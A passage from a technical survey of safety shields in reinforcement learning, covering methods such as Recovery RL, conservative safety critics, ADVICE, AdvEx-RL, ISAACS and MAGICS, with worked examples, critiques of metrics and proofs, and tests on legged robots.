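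Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by successes per violation during training. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, its ratio was about three times that of the next best, though each method had only three runs. The methods it beat in simulation included SQRL's filter, which used the same recorded failures. The comparison somewhat favours Recovery RL, because the researchers tuned the discount factor and threshold for it and then used the same values for the other methods. Recovery RL did much worse on the block task without the scripted failures, but 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good results.

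Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, need no practice environment or scripted failures. The agent learns from the failures it has during the task itself, so some are unavoidable. To keep their number down, they train the critic to overestimate risk by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

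$D$ is the set of recorded transitions. Minimising the second term lowers the scores of recorded actions and raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose in the same states. The squared error keeps the scores of recorded actions close to the values the data support, so training mainly inflates the scores of actions the policy is likely to choose but has rarely taken. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the overestimate.

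While the agent runs, the shield samples an action and samples again if the action's risk score is above the threshold. The implementation draws 100 actions and takes the lowest-scoring one below the threshold, or the lowest-scoring one overall if none is below. As described, this always selects the lowest-scoring of the 100 actions, so the threshold has no effect at this step. The limit on failures still affects how the task policy learns.

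In five simulated tasks, the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues cut the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and earned similar or higher rewards. They also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. One term of the bound is divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, which multiplies it by 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound can easily exceed 100% unless each update is very small. When they set the limit on failures to zero, the agents still failed quite often at first, because the critic had not yet learned which actions were dangerous.

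### How the learning rules did in later tests

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tests the learning rules of SQRL and the conservative critic on two small control problems whose safe states are known. In one, a particle must stay within a range on a line, and in the other, a simplified car moves at constant speed and can only steer. All critics learned from the same random actions. The researchers then measured how often each critic gave a higher risk to an unsafe state than to a safe one.

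SQRL's rule did reasonably well on the particle and poorly on the car, and the conservative rule did worse than SQRL's throughout. A third rule, from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, ranked the states almost perfectly on both. As the researchers acknowledge, this rule had more information than the others because it learns from the distance to failure instead of a yes-or-no failure signal. The result still suggests that a designer who can measure distance to obstacles should give that information to the critic, which could then learn from near misses. A critic trained on costs of 0 and 1 learns only from collisions. The test covered only the learning rules, not the full methods, in which SQRL and the conservative critic normally collect their own data behind a shield.

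### Classifying actions with a contrastive autoencoder

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, which compares each proposed action with recorded examples of safe and unsafe actions. It does not use a Bellman equation.

The agent first runs for 1,000 episodes without a shield. The program labels a state-action pair unsafe if it led directly to a failure such as a collision, and safe if it led directly to the goal or was the first step of an episode. It leaves all other pairs out of the training data. The program then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from them. During training, it adds a contrastive loss to the reconstruction error. This loss pulls two examples with the same label together in the compressed space and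 pushes a safe and an unsafe example apart until they are a set distance from each other.

When the agent proposes an action, the shield compresses the state-action pair and finds its five nearest recorded neighbours. Initially, it allows the action if at least four are safe. The required number rises to five if the last few episodes had more failures than usual, and falls to as few as three if they had fewer. If the shield rejects the action, it tests a grid of alternatives and takes the one with the highest expected reward among those classified as safe. If no alternative passes, it executes the original action, whereas SQRL and the conservative critic would pick the action with the lowest estimated risk.

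Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on four simulated driving tasks with obstacles, in which any collision ended the episode. They report that it had about 50% fewer safety violations than the leading alternatives. The agent often took longer routes and earned less reward, but the reward gap nearly closed when they doubled the time limit. They also tested their own version of the conservative critic, which used a different underlying learning algorithm from the original. It reduced violations only slightly, which they attribute to the small number of failures in its data.

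The headline reduction in violations covers only the 1,000 episodes after ADVICE's shield turns on. If a shield halves the violation rate during those episodes, the total over all 2,000 episodes falls by only a quarter compared with no shield. Reusing a trained shield avoids the initial unshielded period in the new environment. A shield trained on random obstacle layouts cut violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes on a fixed layout.

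ADVICE's labels also limit how early it can detect danger. A truck that can no longer stop in time may still be ten steps from the collision, but only the last of those steps is labelled unsafe. The shield will reject an earlier step only if it resembles a final step from the training data.

### Why learned critics underestimate rare risks

If an action has not yet led to a failure, the risk score that best fits the data is zero. But an action that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of causing no failures in 50 attempts. A critic also spreads this error to earlier actions, because it uses the score as a training target for them. Its estimates are even less reliable for actions the agent has never tried, because no data correct them.

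Choosing the action with the lowest score adds to the problem, because the lowest-scoring of 100 sampled actions may be the safest or may be the one whose risk the critic underestimates most. A fallback policy trained to minimise the critic's score can also learn to prefer underestimated actions. Recovery RL reduces this bias by taking the higher of two critics' scores, but this doesn't help when both critics lack the same data. The conservative loss raises the scores of untried actions only in recorded states, so it doesn't directly protect the agent in states it has never visited, where the critic may make [other errors on unfamiliar inputs].

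Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the fallback policy was already in control when violations occurred. In the block task, it was in control for at least 95% of violations, so the critic had rated the situation as dangerous, though perhaps too late. On the surgical robot, the fallback policy was never in control when a violation occurred. The critic had given an acceptable score to every action that ended in a violation, even though its training data included 649 violations among 6,000 transitions.

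A successful shield also makes the shortage worse, because it prevents the failures the critic would learn from. Recovery RL keeps its scripted failures in the training data partly for this reason. A script produces only the kinds of failure its designer thought of, but an adversary trained to cause failures can find others.

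## Using an adversary's value function as the risk estimator

*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) introduces AdvEx-RL, a method that builds a shield from an adversary. The adversary is a policy that controls the agent and is trained to violate the safety constraint. Its value function is the shield's risk estimator, and the shield's fallback policy learns to act as differently from the adversary as possible. Neither part depends on the task, so one shield can work with any task policy in the same environment.

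In ordinary adversarial training, the agent learns its task while playing against an adversary, which may disturb the environment or, as in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), the agent's observations. AdvEx-RL's adversary trains without an opponent, acts through the agent's controls, and finishes training before the shield is used. It has to cause many failures during training, so the method needs a practice environment, as SQRL does.

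### Stage one: training an agent to fail

The adversary receives the safety cost as its reward. Rahman and colleagues train it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together and adds a bonus for varied behaviour. The adversary maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{adv}}}\big[c(s,a)+\alpha\,H(\pi_{\text{adv}}(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the adversary spreads its choices over the available actions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a truck is on a ramp with a drop on each side. Without the bonus, the adversary might learn to drive off the left side and never try the right. The bonus gives it a higher return for using both.

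The value function follows from a Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{\text{adv}}(s')\big]$$

$$V_{\text{adv}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{adv}}}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi_{\text{adv}}(a\mid s)\big]$$

Apart from the $\alpha$ term, this is the safety-critic equation with the adversary as the continuation policy. The paper omits $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ from the update, although its definitions include both.

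The score includes the entropy bonus, so it is not purely an expected cost. If a truck can choose among four moves at every step and all of them are always harmless, the expected cost is zero, but with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.8$ the bonus alone gives each move a score of about 0.55. Rahman and colleagues treat the score as an expected cost, which is reasonable only if $\alpha$ is small.

### Stage two: training the fallback policy

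The fallback policy $\pi_{\text{f}}$ learns to diverge from the adversary. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{f}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{adv}})=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{f}}}\big[\log\pi_{\text{f}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{adv}}(a\mid s)\big]$$

It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the fallback policy favours actions that the adversary almost never takes.

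Because the fallback policy should also bring the agent back to safety, Rahman and colleagues add a cost term. They train another value function, $Q_{\text{est}}$, towards this target:

$$y=c(s)+\gamma\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi_{\text{f}}$$

The target gives the cost if the fallback policy chooses the next action and the adversary takes over afterward. A low value means the fallback policy has moved the agent to a state from which even the adversary could not easily cause a quick failure. The full objective rewards a high divergence and a low $Q_{\text{est}}$.

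The printed formula for this objective, $\log\pi_{\text{f}}-(Q_{\text{est}}-\log\pi_{\text{adv}})$, has a sign error. It adds the adversary's log-probability, which the divergence subtracts. Maximising the formula would lower the cost but favour the adversary's preferred actions, while minimising it would avoid those actions but raise the cost. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the published code.

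The fallback policy would explore poorly if it started only from states it reached itself, so Rahman and colleagues first generate a run with the adversary, the task policy or random actions. The fallback policy then acts from each state on that run and learns from the result. The adversary's runs are especially useful because they lead up to the obstacles, where the fallback policy will have to take over.

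### The check at runtime

AdvEx-RL uses a post-shield. As in Recovery RL, the fallback policy takes over when a proposed action scores above the risk threshold, but here the score is $Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)$. The designer sets the threshold for each environment with a sensitivity test. The fallback policy stays in control until the task policy proposes an action that scores below the threshold.

The shield operates only after training, so the task policy learns without its protection. In return, the designer can retrain or replace the task policy without retraining the risk estimator, which is not possible with SQRL or Recovery RL.

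### Whether it is enough to differ from a harmful policy

Rahman and colleagues support the method with a theorem: increasing the KL divergence between a policy and the adversary can reduce the probability of a violation. They make three assumptions:

1. If a safe state has an unsafe neighbour, an available action has some chance of leading there. An adversary that controls only the agent's actions can therefore find the danger.
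2. The adversary has explored the environment sufficiently and is optimal, so no other policy has a higher expected cost.
3. Every state has at least one safe neighbour, and some action has a chance of reaching it.

The second assumption is hard to check, because a trained adversary may have missed a way to fail. The third excludes some of the situations where a shield matters most. A truck moving too fast to stop may have no safe neighbour left, and the truck in the cold store has none once it has used up its two steps in cell 4. The third assumption also requires only some chance of reaching safety, so an action with a 1% chance of escape would satisfy it.

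The proof moves from the claim that a policy's expected cost rises as the policy becomes more like the adversary to the conclusion that the cost falls as the policy becomes less like it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a policy can differ from the adversary by failing in another way.

On the ramp, suppose the truck can go left, right or straight on, and that only straight on is safe. One adversary has learned to use both sides and goes left 49.5% of the time, right 49.5% and straight on 1%. Another has learned mainly to drive off the left side and goes left 98% of the time, right 1% and straight on 1%. The divergence of three possible fallback policies is:

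| Fallback policy | Chance of falling | Divergence from two-sided adversary | Divergence from left-sided adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight on | 0% | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Always right | 100% | 0.70 | 4.61 |
| 40% left, 40% right, 20% straight on | 80% | 0.43 | 1.72 |

Against the left-sided adversary, divergence does not distinguish the safe policy from one that falls every time. The two-sided adversary is a better guide because the safe policy diverges from it most. Even with this adversary, more divergence does not always mean less danger. Changing from the mixed policy to "always right" raises the divergence from 0.43 to 0.70, but it also raises the chance of falling from 80% to 100%.

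The largest divergence picks the right policy in the two-sided case because a fully trained SAC adversary takes each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)/\alpha)$, so its least likely action has the lowest $Q_{\text{adv}}$. Diverging as far as possible from an optimal adversary therefore means choosing that action, which is close to what the added cost term does directly. Both the shield and the fallback policy then depend on whether a low $Q_{\text{adv}}$ means low risk.

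### The score as a distance to danger

Suppose every move has a certain outcome, a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.8 and the entropy bonus is negligible. If the adversary needs at least $n$ steps to cause a crash, counting the proposed move as the first, the move scores $0.8^n$:

| Steps to the nearest crash | Score | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | block |
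| 2 | 0.640 | block |
| 3 | 0.512 | block |
| 4 | 0.410 | allow |
| 5 | 0.328 | allow |

With a threshold of 0.5, the shield therefore blocks any move after which the adversary could crash the agent within three steps of the current state. Without the discount factor, every move from which the adversary could ever reach a wall would score 1, no matter how far away the wall is.

The rule applies even where escape is easy. For example, suppose a truck moves one cell at a time and crashes if it drives into a wall. In a corridor four cells wide, an adversary can hit a wall within two moves from any cell. Counting the move that brings the truck to that cell, the crash takes at most three moves, so the shield blocks every move along the corridor. In a corridor five cells wide, it allows only the middle lane. Yet the truck could drive down either corridor without any risk, because its moves always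 work as intended. A truck that could turn away gets the same score, 0.512, as a truck with failed brakes that will certainly hit a wall in three steps.

The shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also keeps its agent a minimum distance from lava, but because the agent may slip. On tiles that aren't slippery, the shield would let the agent walk along the edge of the lava, since it assumes the agent will act as safely as possible after each move.

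An adversary's score can also understate the risk of a random crash. Suppose a truck can cross an icy yard, where its next move has a 5% probability of an immediate crash. If it gets through, the nearest crash is ten steps away, counting from the current state. The move scores $0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.8^{10}$, or about 0.14, and the shield allows it. Even if the probability of an immediate crash were 50%, the score would be only 0.45. Yet the same shield blocks the risk-free move down the four-cell corridor. Lowering the threshold to 0.14 would just stop the move with the 5% risk, but it would also block every move that leaves a crash possible within eight steps.

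A measure of distance is still useful. The reachability rule that did well in the racing study needed measured distances to obstacles, but the adversary's critic can learn a similar measure from crashes alone. The adversary's failures also ease the shortage of training examples that limits other critics. For a robot moving slowly through open space, a wide safety margin may have little downside.

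The margin shrinks if the adversary is weak. If a crash is possible in three steps but the adversary has only learned a route that takes five, the move scores 0.328 instead of 0.512 and passes the check. A poorly trained fallback policy has the opposite effect on a critic that estimates risk under that policy, raising the estimate above the lowest achievable risk.

### How the shield performed under attack

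Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL in three simulated environments called Maze, Navigation 1 and Navigation 2, where the agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, walls or boundaries. They also used tasks from Safety Gym, a collection of safe-learning benchmarks. The three navigation environments come from Thananjeyan and colleagues, who had already compared Recovery RL with six other methods. AdvEx-RL's seven baselines are those six methods and Recovery RL itself:

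- SAC without any safety measure.
- Four methods that build the cost into training: Lagrangian relaxation, a fixed reward penalty, risk-sensitive policy optimisation and a form of reward-constrained policy optimisation.
- SQRL and the model-free version of Recovery RL, which use a safety critic to filter actions.

The researchers replaced the agent's actions, at increasing rates, with either random actions or actions from an adversarial policy. The second method is called the alternative adversarial action (AAA) attack. They left the Maze and Navigation 2 environments as they had been in training. In Navigation 1, they also changed properties such as air resistance and noise, with ten times more variation than in training. They averaged the results over 100 test episodes.

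Without perturbations or changed dynamics, the baselines already had the maximum safety score, so AdvEx-RL could not improve on them. As the perturbation rate rose, most baselines became much less safe, especially under the AAA attack. AdvEx-RL also did worse when the dynamics changed, but it had the best overall results, with safety scores above 75% and combined scores for safety and task success above 80%. Recovery RL came second. SAC also stayed reasonably safe, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to its entropy bonus, which is known to improve robustness.

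The comparison probably favours methods with a shield. No shield could do much if the attack replaced most actions after the shield's check, so AdvEx-RL's good results at high attack rates suggest that its shield checked the replaced actions and could reject them. SAC and the four methods that only build cost into training have no component that could do this. Recovery RL does, which may partly explain its second place, though Rahman and colleagues attribute this to its recorded examples of unsafe behaviour.

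### What a safety score of 75% means

The Safety(%) metric gives an episode 100% if it has no violation. Otherwise, it gives the share of the maximum episode length $T_{\max}$ that passed before the violation:

$$\text{Safety}(\%)=100\times\frac{\text{steps before the violation}}{T_{\max}}$$

A crash at step 90 of 100 therefore scores 90%. An agent that crashes at step 80 in every episode scores 80%, and so does an agent that crashes immediately in one episode out of five and never in the others, although the first agent crashes five times as often. Slow agents also score higher because they take longer to reach the obstacle they will hit, and an agent that never moves scores 100%.

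An average of 75% means that at least a quarter of the episodes, and possibly all of them, ended in a violation. The paper's abstract gives "over 75%" as an average, but its results section gives it as a minimum. Either way, the agent does not satisfy a hard constraint, which would require 100%. An operator also can't use the figure to check whether the probability of a violation stays within a limit, because the number of episodes with a violation can't be calculated from it.

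The second metric, Success-Safety(%), multiplies the safety score by a measure of how close the agent got to its goal:

$$\text{Success-Safety}(\%)=\frac{D_{\max}-D}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}\times\text{Safety}(\%)$$

$D$ is the agent's final distance from the goal, $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance, and $D_{\min}$ is the distance at which the task counts as complete. An agent that crashes at step 90 after coming within $D_{\min}$ of the goal can still score about 90%. These metrics can show that one method survives longer than another under the same attack, but a count of violations per episode would be a better measure of safety.

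### Later work with AdvEx-RL

The same group at Wake Forest University reused AdvEx-RL in *xSRL*, a system for explaining and repairing policies (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024). They took an SAC agent trained without safety measures, searched its recorded behaviour for states with a high estimated risk, and attacked it in those states. With an attack rate of 50%, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. They then added fallback policies from AdvEx-RL and Recovery RL to the agent in turn, and also tested SQRL. AdvEx-RL's fallback policy kept the agent safest.

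This is evidence for the fallback policy but not for the adversary's value function, because *xSRL* uses a different risk estimator. Its shield reuses a critic that the researchers had trained to explain the agent's behaviour. This critic estimates the risk of continuing with the task policy. In the earlier loading dock example, it would estimate the move's risk at 6% instead of 100%. The shield can therefore let the agent work closer to danger, but it no longer suits every task policy.

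Shefin and colleagues also attacked AdvEx-RL with harmful actions from its own adversary, the policy that its fallback policy had learned to diverge from. A different attacker might find failures that this adversary missed. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) describes a harder test for a similar combination of a danger detector and a learned fallback policy. An automated search looks for failures in the original controller and then in the shielded one, so the second search can exploit weaknesses in the shield. According to the paper, the defence has no verifiable guarantee, because the fallback policy may be unreliable even when the detector is accurate.

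Because the task and fallback policies are separate, people can also tell which one chose an action. Rahman and colleagues showed 41 online workers diagrams of AdvEx-RL's behaviour, and about 73% correctly answered a question on how the fallback policy protects the agent. Shefin and colleagues ran a larger study, with 270 participants. Using *xSRL*'s diagrams, participants answered 81.1% of questions correctly for the agent with AdvEx-RL's fallback policy, 78.9% for Recovery RL's and 72.2% for SQRL. But when asked to pick the safer of a protected and an unprotected agent, only 70% chose correctly for AdvEx-RL, compared with 90% for Recovery RL and 83% for SQRL. Each of these groups had 30 people, so the differences are uncertain.

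Rahman and colleagues named multi-agent systems as their next step. The Sabin Center (2026) at Wake Forest reports that Alqahtani has since received a US National Science Foundation grant to work on the safety of such systems.

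## Training the fallback policy and the adversary together

AdvEx-RL's adversary controls the agent itself, so its score measures how soon the agent could cause a failure, even where the agent could easily avoid one. An adversary can instead control the environment, for example by pushing a robot, changing the floor's friction or playing an opponent, while the fallback policy controls the agent and tries to keep it safe. The two learn by playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A fallback policy that keeps the agent safe under the worst disturbance also keeps it safe under every milder one. Much of this work comes from Jaime Fernández Fisac's group at Princeton University, which has applied it mainly to four-legged robots.

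### The safety margin and the value of the game

At each step, the agent takes an action $a$, the adversary picks a disturbance $d$, and the next state is $s'=f(s,a,d)$. The designer limits the disturbance, for example to a force of 50 newtons. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu et al., 2024) treats this limit as part of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the operator promises the public that the robot will work safely. The limit can cover wind, friction, manufacturing tolerances and simulator errors.

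Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, replace the yes-or-no failure signal with a safety margin $g(s)$, a number that is negative exactly when the agent has failed. For a truck on a loading dock, it could be the distance to the edge. The payoff of a game is the smallest margin during the whole run:

$$J=\min_{t}\,g(s_t)$$

The fallback policy tries to make this number large and the adversary tries to make it small. The value $V(s)$ is the payoff from state $s$ if both play perfectly. Since the smallest margin in a run is either the current margin or the smallest one from the next step onwards, the value satisfies the Isaacs equation, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

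$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max_{a}\,\min_{d}\,V\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\Big\}$$

In the inner minimum, the adversary chooses the disturbance that leads to the lowest value. In the maximum, the fallback policy chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. The outer minimum keeps the current margin if it is lower than anything that follows, so a later recovery cannot cancel a failure.

The adversary has an advantage because the minimum is inside the maximum, so it picks the disturbance after the agent has chosen an action. For example, an agent driving a truck across a narrow bridge has to steer before it knows the direction of the next gust. If the order were reversed, the agent would know the gust first and could steer to cancel it exactly.

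The states with $V(s)\ge 0$ form the maximal robust safe set. From any of them, a single fallback policy can keep the agent safe against every disturbance within the limit. This set corresponds to the winning region in the work of Alshiekh and colleagues, but here the states and actions can be continuous.

A learning program can't rely on this equation as it stands, because the equation has false solutions. If no margin is below −100, for instance, a value of −100 in every state satisfies it too. Discounting removes the false solutions. Suppose that the game stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, in which case the payoff is the current margin:

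$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max_{a}\,\min_{d}\,V\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\Big\}$$

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed pair of policies, each update shrinks the largest difference between any two value estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single answer. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the equation approaches the original one.

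### Two updates by hand

Suppose a truck stands on an icy loading dock and its margin is its distance from the edge in metres. At each step it can back away by up to 1 metre, and then a push can move it up to 2 metres towards the edge. A truck that has fallen stays at a margin of −1. Perfect play by both sides therefore moves the truck 1 metre closer to the edge at every step. The updates start from $V=g$, with $\gamma=0.9$:

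| Distance from edge | Starting value | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 m | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 m | 1 | 0.10 | −0.71 |
| 2 m | 2 | 1.10 | 0.29 |

From 1 metre, the truck backs away to 2 metres and the push takes it to the edge. The first update gives a value of $0.1\times1+0.9\times\min\{1,0\}=0.10$. By the second update, the value at the edge has dropped to −0.90, so this update gives a value of $0.1\times1+0.9\times\min\{1,-0.90\}=-0.71$. The value is now negative although the truck is still a metre from the edge. A third update makes the value at 2 metres negative as well.

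Discounting also hides distant failures, as it does in an ordinary safety critic. The value at 4 metres stays positive, at 0.31, no matter how many more updates are made, even though the worst pushes would send the truck over the edge in five steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value is negative as far out as 12 metres.

On a dry dock, the truck can drive 2 metres per step in either direction, which is enough to cancel every push, so its value equals its distance from the edge. If the truck is 3 metres away and the proposed action is to stay put, the worst push leaves it at 1 metre. It can still back away from there, so the shield allows the action.

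Letting an adversary control the truck gives a different answer, because it in effect replaces the maximum over actions with a minimum and leaves out the pushes. On the dry dock, the adversary would drive the truck off the edge two steps after the proposed one. At the discount factor of 0.8 used earlier for AdvEx-RL, staying put scores $0.8^3=0.512$, so a shield with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it even if nothing ever pushes the truck. On the ice, where the truck moves only 1 metre per step, the adversary needs four steps after the proposed one, so staying put scores 0.33 and passes, even though the pushes would force the truck over the edge within three steps whatever it did to escape.

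The Isaacs value is calculated for the worst disturbance and the best response. Like the risk figures of Jansen and colleagues, it holds only if a good fallback policy takes over in time.

### How ISAACS trains both players

A program can solve the Isaacs equation on a grid of states, but only for systems with up to about five or six variables. Nguyen and colleagues put the number needed for an accurate model at 12 for a drone and 30 to 50 for a legged robot. Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety (ISAACS), the method of Hsu and colleagues, approximates the solution with three neural networks: the fallback policy, the adversary and a critic $Q(s,a,d)$ that scores combinations of action and disturbance. Its training repeats these steps:

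1. The two policies play safety games in a simulator. The program records each state, action, disturbance and next state, along with the next state's margin.
2. The program trains the critic on these records using the discounted Isaacs equation.
3. It adjusts the fallback policy to raise the critic's score and the adversary to lower it. As in soft actor-critic, both receive a bonus for varied behaviour.
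4. Hsu and colleagues also play saved versions of the policies against each other and rank them on a leaderboard, so a strong early version isn't lost if a later one is weaker.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, write the target for the critic as:

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,g(s')+\gamma\min\big\{g(s'),\,\bar Q(s',a',d')\big\},\qquad a'\sim\pi_{\text{f}},\;d'\sim\pi_{\text{adv}}$$

The target uses the next action from the current fallback policy $\pi_{\text{f}}$ and the next disturbance from the current adversary $\pi_{\text{adv}}$, without maximizing over actions or minimizing over disturbances. The critic therefore learns the outcome of a game between these two policies rather than between optimal ones. As a result, a weak adversary makes the shield too permissive, as in AdvEx-RL, and a weak fallback policy makes it too cautious.

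### Why training can cycle, and what MAGICS changes

Suppose the adversary pushes a robot from the left, and the fallback policy learns to lean left. The adversary then learns to push from the right, the fallback policy learns to lean right, and the adversary switches back. Each keeps adapting to the other's latest behavior, so the robot may never learn a stance that withstands both pushes.

A game with one number per player shows how the learning rates matter. The fallback player adjusts $\theta$ to raise the payoff and the adversary adjusts $\psi$ to lower it:

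$$J(\theta,\psi)=\theta^2+2\theta\psi+\tfrac12\psi^2$$

If the adversary always finds its best reply, $\psi=-2\theta$, then the payoff is $-\theta^2$, so the fallback player's best choice is $\theta=0$. But if both players take gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, they spiral away from this solution by about 6% per update. If the adversary's learning rate is four times as high, the spiral shrinks by about 6% per update and the players converge to the solution.

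MAGICS, short for Minimax Actors Guided by Implicit Critic Stackelberg, likewise gives the adversary a higher learning rate, which keeps it close to its best reply while the fallback policy changes slowly. It also changes the critic's update. An ordinary update treats both policies as fixed, although a change in the critic alters what they learn next. MAGICS adds a correction for their reaction:

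$$D_\omega L=\nabla_\omega L-h_1^{\top}H^{-1}h_2$$

Here $L$ is the critic's squared error and $\omega$ its parameters. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the players' payoff with respect to the parameters of both policies, $h_1$ describes how a change in the critic shifts the policies' gradients, and $h_2$ describes how a change in the policies affects the critic's error. With soft actor-critic, a full calculation takes about 10.5 times as long as an ordinary update, and approximating $H$ reduces this to about 1.8 times.

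Wang and colleagues prove that the training converges with probability 1 to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. The proof also requires that the adversary learn sufficiently faster than the fallback policy, that the critic's learning rate shrink relative to the policies' rates, and that the functions and sampling noise be well behaved. They also show that small disturbances can push the policies away from a non-equilibrium point where all gradients are zero.

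At a local equilibrium, no small change to the adversary makes it more harmful, but a large change might. For example, an adversary that always pushes the robot's shoulder may have to pass through many less harmful pushes before reaching a more harmful push to the hip. The theorem also does not guarantee that training from random initial networks will come near an equilibrium, and it does not cover the approximation of $H$ that the researchers used to save time.

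### Two ways to use the networks at runtime

The quicker way is to threshold the critic, as Recovery RL and AdvEx-RL do. The adversary network supplies a disturbance $d$, and the shield accepts the proposed action if $Q(s,a,d)$ is at least zero. This takes only a few network evaluations, but errors in the critic directly affect the decision.

The slower way is to simulate what would happen next. A gameplay filter, the shield introduced by Nguyen and colleagues, plays a short game before it accepts an action:

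1. The simulator starts from the robot's current state and carries out the proposed action.
2. The fallback policy takes over, while the adversary applies the disturbances it has learned.
3. If the fallback policy wins, the robot carries out the proposed action. If it loses, the robot carries out the fallback policy's action instead.

A simulation of limited length can't show that the robot will stay safe forever. The fallback policy therefore wins only if, within a set number of steps and without a failure, it reaches a target set where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as a stable stance. With a target margin $\ell(s)$ that is at least zero inside the target set, the Isaacs equation becomes:

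$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max\big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a\min_d V\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\big\}\Big\}$$

With the additional maximum, the fallback policy can win by already being in the target set or by reaching it later. Any failure on the way still counts as a loss because of the minimum with $g(s)$.

The simulation measures how well this fallback policy performs against this adversary, so it can reveal that the critic is too optimistic. An adversary that is too weak would go undetected, because the simulation tests only the disturbances that adversary chooses.

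Hsu and colleagues' own shield accounts for every disturbance within the limit. It simulates the fallback policy once to get a reference path, then calculates all the states the vehicle could reach while a second controller keeps it close to that path. If none of these states involves a collision, the shield accepts the proposed action. Because of this check, the learned fallback policy needs no guarantee of its own.

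Hsu and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst disturbance on a grid. Under that disturbance, the shield had no violations. The learned networks used directly, without the shield's calculation, mostly did well but had some violations. The guarantee makes the shield less permissive. Hsu and colleagues call it moderately conservative, while Nguyen and colleagues note that it intervened five times as often as the least restrictive safe filter. Gameplay filters avoid most of this caution by not checking all disturbances.

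### Tests on four-legged robots

Nguyen and colleagues built gameplay filters for two different four-legged robots, using a model with 36 state variables and 12 motor commands. According to the paper, these were the first safety filters for legged robots to use the full model; earlier ones relied on simplified models that are accurate only near a normal walking gait. The researchers trained the filters in simulation and used them on the real robots without further training. They report that the filters kept the robots safe under strong tugs and on terrain not included in the simulator.

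Wang and colleagues compared MAGICS with ISAACS on a Unitree Go2, a robot dog. They trained both for 1.5 million steps in simulation, with an adversary that could apply up to 50 newtons, and then used each in a shield that intervenes when the critic's value crosses a threshold. A person tugged the robot from different angles. With MAGICS, the robot stayed up for the whole 25-second test, with a peak force above 120 newtons, while with ISAACS it fell at a force below 120 newtons. This is only modest evidence that MAGICS is better, because a person's tugs vary between tests and the comparison rests on one reported force record for each method.

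The target set has to be chosen carefully. In *Winning a Won Game* (September 2026), a Go2 jumps across a 25 cm gap.

In simulation, a learned adversary also pushes the robot's torso with up to 30 newtons of force. A filter that only had to get the robot to the far side often did so, but left it liable to fall on landing, because reaching the far side had already won the game. The filter proposed in *Winning a Won Game* also requires a safe landing and continued safety afterwards, and it succeeded significantly more often than both alternatives.

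The adversary can also be another player. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS to train robots for competitive games, including a touchdown game with 62 observed variables and 12 action variables. Each robot's fallback policy learns against an opponent that tries only to make it fail. The resulting filter does not depend on the robot's task. At runtime, it simulates the opponent's worst-case action before it allows the robot's action.

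### Barrier functions from the same game

A shield that thresholds the critic at zero intervenes only when the next state would otherwise be unsafe. If the critic slightly overestimates safety, the fallback policy takes over too late. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how much of the safety margin the agent may use up in one step. Engineers usually design such functions by hand from a known model, and the resulting safe sets often cover only part of the maximal robust safe set.

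Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove that the exact solution of the undiscounted Isaacs equation is itself a barrier function, and that it covers the whole set. Their filter accepts an action if:

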